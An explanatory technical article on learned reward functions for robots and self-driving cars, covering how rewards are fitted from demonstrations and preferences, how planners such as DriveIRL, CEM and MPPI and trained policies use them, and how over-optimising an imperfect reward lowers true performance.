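# Learned rewards in planners and in trained policies for robots and vehicles

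## What is a learned reward, and what are the two ways to use it?

A learned reward is a function that assigns a score to a robot's state, an action or a whole motion. Engineers fit it to data instead of writing it by hand, because people can often show or recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. The data usually record how people drive, which of two motions they prefer, or how they rate what a robot did. Engineers can use a learned reward in two ways. A planner can use it to compare possible motions while the robot moves, or a training program can use it beforehand to train a neural network, which then controls the robot without using the reward again.

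A wheeled robot is in an office corridor, and a person is walking towards it. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, here the walls and the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. An action is a command for the next fraction of a second, here a forward speed and a turning rate. A trajectory is the sequence of positions or actions over a fixed time, such as the three seconds the robot takes to get past the person. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A simulator is a program that runs such a model repeatedly, so engineers can test behaviour without a real corridor. The reward gives each step a score, and the trajectory's score is the sum of the step scores.

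A robot with a learned reward still needs a way to choose its actions. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as producing an action directly from the state, and a planner as selecting one by evaluating candidates with a model. Both are meant to maximize the learned reward, which only approximates the true objective, or what people want from the robot. In the corridor example, they want it to reach its destination without hurting the person or making them uneasy.

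### Where the reward comes from

Suppose an operator steers the robot through the corridor by remote control for an afternoon. The recordings are evidence of what the operator was trying to achieve, and inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from them to a reward. The difficulty is that nobody steers perfectly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this by treating a demonstration as a draw from a probability distribution over trajectories τ:

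P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Many distributions would match the average features of the demonstrations (miles on each type of road, number of left turns). This one has the highest entropy of them, so it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match those averages.

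Fitting compares the demonstrations with the model's predicted trajectories. A feature's weight in the reward goes up if the demonstrations contain more of it on average and down if they contain less, and fitting stops when the averages agree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward this way to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

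Steering varies continuously, so Z can't be added up exactly as it can over a road network's finite list of segments. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) estimated it from a sample of feasible trajectories. Their reward for driving through roundabouts combined speed relative to the limit, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and distance to the other car. They used one reward for all the recorded drivers, so it is an average that may not fit any single driver well.

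Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For this case Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of one or two seconds each and asked which was better. They fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their rewards. A clip scored 2 should beat a clip scored 1 about 73% of the time, and a clip scored 0 about 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the gap in points between two players in the same way to predict who wins. Training adjusts the reward until the predicted percentages fit the recorded answers as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and assumed that 10% of answers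 were random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

The data can also come from a program or a model instead of people. Engineers may have a quality measure that they trust but cannot run on the robot, because it is too slow or because it uses facts that only a simulator has, such as everyone's exact position. They can train a network to imitate it. Christiano and colleagues ran control experiments in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to compare scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts, and trains the reward on its answers. A reward learned this way reproduces the measure's flaws and adds its own errors of imitation.

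Robot projects also combine the sources. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) started from recordings of robots that people had driven around a university campus. Annotators looked at the robot's camera view and answered five yes-or-no questions about whether it could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. A formula used the answers and the operator's command to rank a grid of alternative commands, and the reward network learned to reproduce the rankings.

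### Why the data leave the reward open

None of this data determines a unique reward. Ziebart and colleagues noted the extreme case, in which every state earns zero and so every trajectory is optimal, including the demonstrated ones. The exponential formula excludes that answer whenever people show a real preference, but many other rewards still fit the data. Adding the same constant to both clips' rewards leaves every Bradley-Terry percentage unchanged. The data doesn't determine the scale either, because a strong preference with careless answers looks the same as a weak preference with careful ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy "trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

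More data would not settle it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous with unlimited data from each type of source. Demonstrations by a noisily rational person, for example, cannot tell a reward R from

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after action a, γ is a discount just below one that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any function of the state. This is often harmless. Over a long task the added terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting state, so both rewards have the same best policy.

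This cancellation happens only over the whole task. If a planner adds up reward for only H steps, an extra term γ^H·Φ(final state) remains, and it differs between candidate trajectories. Two rewards that are interchangeable for training a policy over full tasks can therefore rank a planner's short candidates differently, unless the planner also estimates the value beyond its horizon.

A change of environment causes a worse problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the dynamics differ between training and deployment, many kinds of data leave the reward in the deployment environment essentially unconstrained. The result assumes that the reward depends on the next state as well as the current one, and it describes what can go wrong in principle, not what a typical network will do. Practitioners regularly face a milder form of the problem, because successful demonstrations contain few failures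 and so give little information about how bad a failure is. Seneviratne and colleagues added about 100 short recordings that stop just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour, to offset a data set made up almost entirely of successes.

### Search at run time, or training beforehand

In the corridor, a planner would predict where several commands lead, score the resulting trajectories, start following a good one and repeat the procedure a moment later. This is called model predictive control (MPC) when the planner looks a short way ahead and executes only the first action before planning again. The alternative is to train a policy beforehand, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error aimed at collecting more reward. *AMBI* (2026) calls the first approach decision-time planning because it improves the current decision, and the second background planning because it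 improves a policy that the robot reuses across decisions.

| | Search at run time | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Needed on board | The reward, a dynamics model, an estimate of the current state, a source of candidate motions | The trained network and its sensor inputs |
| Work before deployment | Fit the reward; build or fit the dynamics model | Fit the reward; train the policy in a simulator, on recorded data or on a real robot |
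| Work at each control step | Predict and score many trajectories | Run the network once |
| When the reward changes | Load the new reward and retune the search | Train the policy again |

HALO used one learned reward both in a planner and to train a policy. In the planner, the reward was an additional cost term inside model predictive control (MPC). For the policy, Seneviratne and colleagues trained a network offline, from recorded data alone, and it ran at about 50 decisions per second on a laptop. The reward scores a command by projecting the path it would produce onto the current camera image, so the planner doesn't have to predict future images.

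The main reason to train a policy beforehand is to save time during control. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out that state estimation, prediction, constraint checks and communication must all finish before each control deadline, and that training moves much of this computation to a stage without deadlines. The drawback is that a trained policy is harder to change. If the building's manager decides that the robot should keep a wider distance from people, the planner can use the revised reward at its next step, but the policy still has the old preference built into its weights. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe MPC as inherently adaptable, while RL adapts through retraining, and a changed cost function may require a whole new training data set.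 They call their comparison simplified, and it has exceptions. For example, an engineer can give a policy the preferred distance as an input, provided that the training covered a range of distances.

The two uses are also less distinct than the table suggests. *AMBI* runs RL updates at decision time, while *LePlanner* (2026) trains a network to do a planner's work. *LePlanner*'s comparison with a search planner relies as much on the computation needed for each decision as on success rates.

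### One formula behind both

Search and training have a common target. Both start from a reference distribution, the behaviour the robot would show without the reward, such as a policy copied from demonstrations. Both then shift probability towards trajectories with higher scores:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ is a temperature that sets how much a difference in score counts. The formula solves a definite problem. Suppose we want a distribution q with a high average reward that also stays close to the reference p. Closeness here means a low KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Lee shows, in terms of costs instead of rewards, that for every possible q

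average reward under q − λ·KL(q, p) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(q, q*)

where q* is the distribution in the formula and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. The term λ·log Z does not depend on q. The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best choice.

A planner approximates q* for the current state by weighting a limited number of sampled candidates, while training approximates it for all states at once with one network. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows that the exponential weights in a widely used sampling planner solve the same KL-penalised objective that developers use to train policies on human feedback. Not every planner or training method contains the penalty in this exact form, but most trade off score against distance from the reference.

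Suppose the corridor robot has three equally likely paths. It can pass the person on the left (score 2), pass on the right (score 1) or stop and wait (score 0). At λ = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At λ = 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the left pass, and at λ = 10, the three weights are almost equal. Lowering λ strengthens the search, which also improves behaviour if the scores are correct.

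Suppose the top score is wrong. The person is about to turn into a doorway on the left, so passing there is really worth −1, but the training data included no such situation. The other two scores are right.

| λ | Left | Right | Wait | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.07 | −0.03 |
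| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | −0.42 |
| 0.1 | >0.99 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The learned score rises from row to row while the true value falls. This is called over-optimisation. A single wrong score is enough to cause it if the search is strong and the error is at the top of the ranking, because the search selects the highest-scoring options.

The reference preserves some of the demonstrators' caution at λ = 1, but almost none at λ = 0.1. If the demonstrators passed on the left only once in a hundred times and split the rest evenly between the other two options, the left pass gets 4% of the weight at λ = 1 and 99.8% at λ = 0.1.

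Maximum entropy learning assumes that people choose trajectories with probability proportional to exp(R). With a uniform reference and λ = 1, the formula reproduces this model of human behaviour. With λ below 1, the robot favours high-scoring trajectories more strongly than the people it learned from, and as λ falls, the data provide less evidence that the scores are still accurate for the trajectories it chooses. A planner also needs retuning after a change of reward, because the reward's scale is not firmly fixed. If a new round of labelling doubles all the scores, leaving λ unchanged has the same effect as halving λ under the old scores.

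### Errors in the reward, the model and the optimiser

When the robot brushes against someone, a wrong reward is only one possible cause. In the table, the reward overrated the left pass. In another case, the scores may be right and the dynamics model wrong. For example, the model predicts that the robot will stop within half a metre, but the floor is wet and the actual trajectory differs from the one that was scored. Lee warns that an optimiser may favour actions that exploit such a model error, and that more samples do not remove the bias.

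The optimiser can also fail when the reward and the model are both correct. Reiter and colleagues note that the usual numerical methods for MPC generally converge to a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Finding the global optimum is guaranteed only for convex problems. Many sampling planners execute a weighted average of their candidates, and Lee observes that two safe paths on opposite sides of an obstacle can average into a collision, as would happen with paths to the left and right of the person in the corridor.

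A trained policy can have the same errors, but they arise earlier. Model error comes from the simulator or the recorded data, and optimiser error comes from stopping training too soon or using a network too small to represent the best behaviour.

The errors can hide one another. At λ = 10 the optimiser is so weak that the corridor robot barely acts on its mistaken score, which makes a bad reward look acceptable. If an engineer then strengthens the search, the behaviour will get worse, and the engineer may well blame the search rather than the reward.

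In simulation, researchers can find which learned part causes poor performance by replacing one part at a time with a perfect one. Bakshi and Bose tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They treated the benchmark's hand-written reward as the true objective and learned a reward from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. With strong search, the true reward and the exact simulator, the runner earned 980 points. Replacing only the simulator with a learned dynamics model cut the score to 688. Replacing only the true reward with the learned one cut it to 262, well below the 412 of the copied policy from which the search started. With both learned parts, the score was 255. Each score averages only 10 or 20 runs, but the gap is wide, and on this task the error in the reward lowered the score far more than the error in the model did.

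On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the problem came from the optimiser. Even with the true reward and the exact simulator, stronger search lowered the return from 575 to 396. The planner looked 20 steps ahead, and most runs ended in falls beyond that horizon.

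## How does a planner choose a motion with a learned reward?

The corridor robot had only three paths, but a car in city traffic can combine braking, accelerating and steering in endless ways, and its planner has about a tenth of a second to pick one. In a common design, the planner generates a limited number of candidate trajectories, discards the ones that fail a safety check, and scores the rest with the learned reward. The car starts to follow the candidate with the highest score, and the planner repeats the steps from the new position.

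In this design, the reward can only rank the motions that remain after the other two steps, so even a perfect reward won't help if the generator produces no suitable motion.

### Replacing hand-tuned rewards

Engineers used planners like this long before rewards were learned from data. They wrote a score with terms for smoothness, speed and distance to obstacles, and adjusted the weight of each term by hand in simulation and on the road. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, automated this adjustment for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. For each recorded moment of human driving, their software generated random trajectories the car could have followed instead. It then trained a small neural network to score the human's trajectory above the random ones.

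Fan and colleagues compared trajectories only within the same moment of driving. A speed that is normal on a highway is dangerous in a crowded street, so a network that compares across scenes may learn to tell roads apart instead of good driving from bad. They used more than 1,000 hours of driving and 2.8 billion random trajectories. In over 3,400 simulated cases, the planner kept its forward acceleration within the set limit 99.3% of the time, against 86.8% with a reward trained across scenes, and neither version had a collision. Cars with the tuned reward also drove more than 25,000 miles on roads between April and July 2018, but this is weak evidence of safety without a count of interventions.

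Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen compared learned reward weights with an expert's in *Driving with Style* (2019). Their planner searched about 4,000 candidates per cycle and scored each with a weighted sum of 12 features, such as acceleration, jerk and distance from the lane centre. They fitted the weights by maximum entropy, using the planner's own candidates to estimate the normalising constant Z. When they started from the expert's weights, learning brought the chosen trajectory closer to the human's by 22% on a straight test section and 4% on a winding one. When they started from random weights, the improvements were 73% and 43%. These results suggest that learning could match and slightly beat an expert at tuning a driving style, though closeness to a human's path is also roughly what the training aimed for. The tests used static scenes with object recognition switched off,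 so they don't show how the learned weights would perform among other cars.

### DriveIRL: generate, check and score

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested a learned reward in dense traffic. Their planner, DriveIRL, drove a car of the self-driving company Motional on the Las Vegas Strip. Its scoring step was learned, and engineers wrote the other two steps by hand.

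The generator combines the lane ahead with a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted, the generator uses smooth curves to lead it back to the lane centre. This usually gives 50 to 150 candidates.

The safety filter then tests whether the car could still brake safely after starting each candidate trajectory. It simulates the car following the candidate for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the candidate. A trajectory that accelerates towards a queue of cars can therefore pass if the car could still stop in time after the first second. By then the planner has checked a new set of candidates and chosen again. The protection depends on the assumed braking rates, and a driver making an emergency stop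 on dry asphalt can brake about twice as hard as 3.5 m/s².

The scorer has only about 88,700 adjustable parameters because it works from six prepared features rather than camera images. One is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit another road user, calculated at several points along the candidate trajectory. Another describes the gap to the vehicle ahead and both vehicles' speeds. The others are the maximum jerk, the maximum sideways acceleration, how closely the car keeps to the speed limit, and how well the trajectory continues the car's movement over the past second. The network gives each feature a score between −1 and 1 that also depends on the other features, then adds up the six scores using learned weights.

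The data were 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours of expert driving, of which three fifths went into training. In each scene, the candidate closest to what the human did counts as the right answer, τ*. Its probability P(τ*) comes from the maximum entropy formula, where Z is easy to compute because the sum runs over only a hundred or so candidates. Training minimises

loss = −(1 − P(τ*))² · log P(τ*)

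The first factor, focal weighting, reduces the influence of scenes that the network already gets right. It cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.001 at P = 0.9, but only from 2.30 to 1.87 at P = 0.1. Most recorded driving is easy (the car was stopped in 29% of the scenes), and without this factor the easy scenes would count for more.

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested variants of the scorer on 1,000 recorded scenes. The simulated car followed its own plans for ten seconds while the other road users moved as recorded. With all six features, the collision score was 0.001, where lower is better. Without time-to-collision, it rose to 0.055, and the tailgating score rose from 0.015 to 0.070. Much of the learned reward's safety therefore came from a quantity that engineers had chosen and calculated. Allowing possibly unsafe candidates to count as the right answer also raised the collision score, to 0.036.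 Removing the feature for the past second lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.70, presumably because without it, a planner that chooses afresh every moment can switch back and forth between candidates.

On 3,000 held-out scenes, the safety filter lowered the collision score from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating score from 0.017 to 0.006. Progress and comfort each fell by 0.015.

### From the Las Vegas Strip to a tree search

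Without the filter, DriveIRL drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on the Strip. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it. With the filter, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the rules required every takeover. These distances are too short to compare the two versions. The training data left out lane changes because the aim was to learn how to follow traffic at a suitable speed, so the road test is evidence only that DriveIRL learned to choose its speed within a lane.

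Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, drove both versions further on public roads in Las Vegas, together with a successor.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving | Miles per report of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without filter | 64.3 | 1.43 | 5.85 | 1.74 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | More than 115.8 | 1.40 |
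| TreeIRL (tree search and learned scorer) | 268.4 | 17.89 | 134.2 | 2.42 |

The filter reduced safety takeovers by a factor of almost five, but the car drove too slowly more often and was less comfortable. Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the generator. Most of its candidates brake or accelerate too much for the situation, so there may be no comfortable ones left for the scorer to pick after the filter removes the unsafe ones.

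TreeIRL uses a scorer of the same design, now trained on 1,360 hours of driving, and replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible futures in which each branch is one of five values of jerk, held for half a second. In each round, it starts from the present and follows the branches with the best results so far, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches an untried branch, it adds that branch to the tree and simulates driving from there with a simple car-following rule, up to eight seconds ahead. It uses the result to update the estimated value of every branch along the way. After 400 rounds, which take about 10 milliseconds, it completes 100 trajectories from the most-visited parts of the tree and passes them to the scorer.

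The tree search uses a hand-written reward, with penalties for collisions, harsh acceleration and driving below the speed limit. The learned reward only chooses the most human-like trajectory from those the search supplies. Tomov and colleagues describe this as leaving safety to the search and comfort to the learned reward, although on the road the learned reward improved both. The evidence is still limited, because the figures work out to only about 15 safety takeovers each for tree search alone and for TreeIRL. Drivers took over whenever they judged the car's behaviour unsafe, and when the team simulated these moments again, a substantial number would not have led to a collision. TreeIRL also plans only the car's speed, along a fixed path.

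### Sampling in rounds: the cross-entropy method and MPPI

A tree is practical with five choices every half second. But if the corridor robot needs a speed and a turning rate every 0.2 seconds, a three-second plan contains 30 numbers, and ten possible values for each would give 10³⁰ plans. Sampling planners instead try a few hundred random plans and use their scores to decide which plans to try next.

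The cross-entropy method, or CEM, works like this:

1. Draw 200 plans at random. Each of the 30 numbers comes from its own bell curve, centred on a first guess.
2. Run every plan through the dynamics model and add up the learned reward along the predicted trajectory.
3. Keep the 20 plans with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Calculate the mean and the spread of each number across these 20 plans, and use them as the new bell curves.
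5. Repeat from the first step, for example five times.

The robot executes the first command of the final average plan and then replans. It usually starts the next search from the rest of that plan, shifted forward by one step. The sample sizes here are examples, and engineers set them according to the computing time available.

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, makes many copies of the current plan and adds different random noise to the commands in each. It runs every copy through the dynamics model and scores it. The new plan is an average of all the copies, each weighted in proportion to exp(score/λ). This is the formula from the previous section, with the random noise around the current plan as the reference distribution. The robot executes the first command, shifts the plan forward and samples again.

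The difference is easiest to see when the plan is a single number. Suppose the robot only has to decide how many metres, x, to move to the right, and its learned reward is −(x − 0.6)², which is highest at x = 0.6. Both methods draw the same five samples, and CEM keeps the best two.

| Sample x | Score | Weight in CEM | Weight in MPPI, λ = 0.1 | Weight in MPPI, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.96 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
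| −0.2 | −0.64 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| New average | | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

CEM would draw its next samples around 0.70, with a spread of 0.2. With λ = 0.1, MPPI's average is already close to the best value, but λ = 1 gives poor samples so much weight that the average is further away.

CEM uses only the order of the scores, so it returns the same plan if a new reward doubles them all. MPPI also uses the size of the differences between scores. An engineer who swaps in a new reward therefore has to retune MPPI but can often keep CEM's settings.

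CEM and MPPI both average over samples, so a safe plan that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right can combine into a collision. More rounds of CEM usually settle on one side, and a low λ lets one side dominate in MPPI. These settings also strengthen the search, which increases the risk of over-optimisation. Engineers can add a safety check to either method by discarding plans that fail it or by subtracting a large penalty from their scores.

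### Following the slope of a learned cost

Sampling treats the reward as a black box. If the reward and the dynamics model are both smooth functions, as many neural networks are, a program can also calculate how the total score would respond to a small change in each command. Control engineers usually write this in terms of a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. For a plan of commands u₀, u₁, … with predicted states x₀, x₁, …, the calculation is

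xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

J = Σ cost(xₜ, uₜ)

new u = old u − α · ∂J/∂u

Here f is the dynamics model, J is the total cost and α is the step size. The slope ∂J/∂u for an early command includes its effect on every later state, because turning now changes where the robot will be for the rest of the plan. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates all 30 slopes with about as much computation as a few simulations. The program repeatedly adjusts the plan and recalculates the slopes until time runs out or the total cost stops falling. In the example with one number, starting at x = 0 with a step size of 0.25 gives 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, approaching the best value of 0.6.

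Gradient-based optimisation scales well to long plans, and industrial MPC solvers use refined versions of it that also respect hard limits on speed or steering. It is harder to use with a learned cost, because training fits the network's values or rankings on the recorded data but doesn't directly fit the slopes that the optimiser follows. Those slopes can be wrong even where the values are nearly right. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision has no useful slope, so engineers replace it with one that rises gradually as the gap shrinks. The optimiser can also get stuck in a local optimum. If it starts with a plan that passes on the left, it will not find a better one that passes on the right.

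One remedy is to choose the side by sampling and then refine the plan with gradients. In Motional's test cars, the learned scorer similarly chose a trajectory, and an MPC program with a hand-written cost then turned it into one that the car could physically follow. The car therefore drives a slightly different trajectory from the one that the reward scored. The extra step can also be slow. Tomov and colleagues measured an average planning time of 73 milliseconds with a thorough version of this step and 15 milliseconds with a light one. DriveIRL drove better with the thorough version. Tree search generally gave a more comfortable ride with the light one, probably because the thorough version's delay made its braking commands build up.

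### Scorers that imitate a benchmark

The driving scorers so far learned from what people did. Many newer ones learn from a simulator's marks, and much of this work uses a benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NAVSIM*. It contains about 12,000 test moments from real driving, chosen so that simply keeping the same speed and direction usually fails. The planner receives the sensor data and commits to one trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that trajectory while the other road users follow their recorded paths, and calculates the PDM score, or PDMS:

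PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

All five parts lie between 0 and 1. NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. These two multiply the rest, so crashing into another road user or putting a wheel off the road makes the whole score zero, while hitting a static object halves it. EP is progress along the route compared with a safe upper estimate. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a minimum time-to-collision, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits. A trajectory with 80% progress and a 1 on every other part scores 11/12, or 0.92. If it also comes too close to another car, TTC drops to 0 and the score falls to 0.50.

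The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score, EPDMS, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

The new multipliers are for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TL). LK is lane keeping, and EC is extended comfort, which falls when successive plans are inconsistent.

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same formula to choose among its own proposals, so the formula is itself a hand-written reward. A car on the road cannot calculate it exactly because that requires everyone's true positions and future movements. Developers therefore calculate it for recorded scenes and train a network to predict it from sensor data. The winning entry in the benchmark's 2024 competition did this and combined the predicted marks with a score for resemblance to human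 driving. It later reached a PDMS of 91.3 out of 100 on the benchmark's public test, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser, a well-known network that outputs a single trajectory.

The scorer succeeded partly because it had learned to predict the same formula that decided the ranking. That formula, PDMS, rates one proposed trajectory against a fixed future, and the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out. Dauner and colleagues compared PDMS with 15-second closed-loop tests for 151 planners. For every type of planner they tried, PDMS agreed with the closed-loop results better than the older measure of similarity to human driving did. They still warn that a high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving. PDMS also ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and never treats the car as at fault when it is hit from behind.

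### Fixed lists and freely generated trajectories

One way to train a scorer of this kind is to use a fixed list of trajectories. Developers group hundreds of thousands of recorded trajectories by similarity and keep one from each group, often 8,192 in total. They simulate every trajectory on the list in every training scene, which gives the scorer thousands of scores per scene to learn from, including many for bad driving. On the road, the scorer chooses from the same list, so it has trained on every trajectory it rates, even if the scene is new. However, the best motion may fall between two trajectories on the list.

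In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) use a network to generate the candidate trajectories for each scene. Their planner, DrivoR, produces 64 of them from four camera images. Training corrects only the trajectory closest to the human's, which leaves the others free to differ. A second network predicts six separate scores for each trajectory and is trained against the simulator's scores. On validation scenes, PDMS rose from 80.1 with one trajectory to 90.0 with 64, but 128 brought no further gain.

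DrivoR separates trajectory generation from scoring. The scorer receives only the finished trajectory from the generator, and the scorer's errors do not feed back into the generator. This stops the generator from drifting towards trajectories that a half-trained scorer overrates. DrivoR reached a PDMS of 90.0 with full separation, 86.8 with two networks but no barrier between them, and 84.7 with one shared network.

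To compare the approaches, Kirby and colleagues used their image network in GTRS, a planner that chooses from a fixed list of candidate motions. On a difficult test with artificially altered scenes, this version of GTRS reached an EPDMS of 45.8, and DrivoR reached 48.3. They credit DrivoR's scorer, but DrivoR also had different candidates, so its higher score could come from the scorer, the candidates, or both.

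Predicting the marks separately also lets engineers change priorities without retraining the scorer. The simulator's collision mark is usually 0 or 1, but the scorer predicts a value in between, like a probability. Suppose candidate A has a predicted collision mark of 0.99 and 70% progress, candidate B has 0.90 and full progress, and all other marks are perfect. The PDMS formula gives A 0.87 and B 0.90, so the planner chooses B, the riskier trajectory. If an engineer raises the collision mark to the tenth power, A gets 0.79 and B only 0.35. Kirby and colleagues used this exponent, along with other changes, for the second version of NAVSIM. The car became more cautious and made less progress.

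DrivoR's best version scored 94.6 on the original benchmark, close to the human drivers' 94.8. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, the NAVSIM-trained planner completed only about half of each route on average, though this was the best result among the methods compared. The scenes came from other data sets and DrivoR had no extra training for them, so unfamiliar surroundings may be part of why it did worse in the simulator.

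When a planner generates trajectories freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, its scorer may have to score kinds of trajectory on which it never trained. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, first trained their scorer on a fixed list and then retrained it on their generator's proposals, with new marks from the simulator. They mixed in random trajectories from the list because nearly all the proposals were good and the scorer still had to recognise bad ones. Their generator takes the desired marks as an input, so it can be set to produce high-scoring trajectories before the scorer chooses among them. Its first proposal reached a PDMS of 89.4, and choosing among 64 raised this to 92.9, mostly through better progress. The worst proposal in each scene averaged 69.3, compared with 20.2 for iPad, an earlier planner that also generates candidates freely. With candidates this good,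 a scoring mistake is more likely to slow the car than to cause a crash.

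## How is a policy trained on a learned reward, and what does it keep of it?

A planner uses its learned reward at every decision, while policy training uses one millions of times before the robot is deployed. The same basic training loop can be used for a drone, a robot arm or a car.

### The training loop

For the corridor robot, engineers would start from the operator's recordings and train a network to reproduce the operator's command in each recorded state. This step, called behavioural cloning, gives them a policy that already drives tolerably and that serves as the reference distribution. Reinforcement learning then improves it in a loop:

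1. Run the current policy in a simulator, with some randomness in its actions.
2. Score every step with the learned reward.
3. For each action, calculate how much more reward followed than the policy earns on average from that state. This difference is the action's advantage.
4. Adjust the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one become less likely.
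5. Limit how far the new policy moves from the copied one, and start again.

The fourth step uses the policy gradient:

change in the weights ∝ average of [A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and A is the advantage. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the network's weights to make that action more likely. The advantage scales this move, and a negative advantage reverses it. The calculation doesn't need the slope of the reward or of the simulator, so any program that returns a number can serve as the reward.

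Suppose the corridor robot's policy picks its three paths equally often. Their learned scores of 2, 1 and 0 average 1, so the advantages are +1 for passing on the left, 0 for passing on the right and −1 for waiting. One update might change the probabilities to 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. Further updates would push the probability of passing on the left towards 1, whether or not its score is correct.

A KL penalty stops this short. Training then maximises

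average learned reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the copied policy and β has the same role as the planner's temperature λ. At β = 1, the copied policy earns 1.00 and pays no penalty. Always passing on the left earns 2 but pays 1.10, which leaves 0.90. The best mixture is the planner's at λ = 1 (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), which earns 1.58 − 0.27 = 1.31. The solution favours higher-scoring actions only within the reference policy's support, as *PreferenceFlow* (2026) points out, so a path that the copied policy never takes keeps a probability of zero.

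Many robot projects use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which usually limits each update by clipping instead. Once an action has become, for example, 20% more or less likely than under the policy that collected the data, PPO's objective gives no further reward for changing its probability in that direction. This keeps each update small, but many small updates can still add up to a large change from the copied policy. Clipping can still be enough for learning a task. *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from preferences between short segments of behaviour, did no better with a KL penalty than with clipping in simulated robot control.

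PPO also needs a lot of practice. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) consider it too inefficient for training on real robots, so they reuse recorded attempts. Training only on logged data avoids risky practice, but the policy cannot learn what happens after an unrecorded action.

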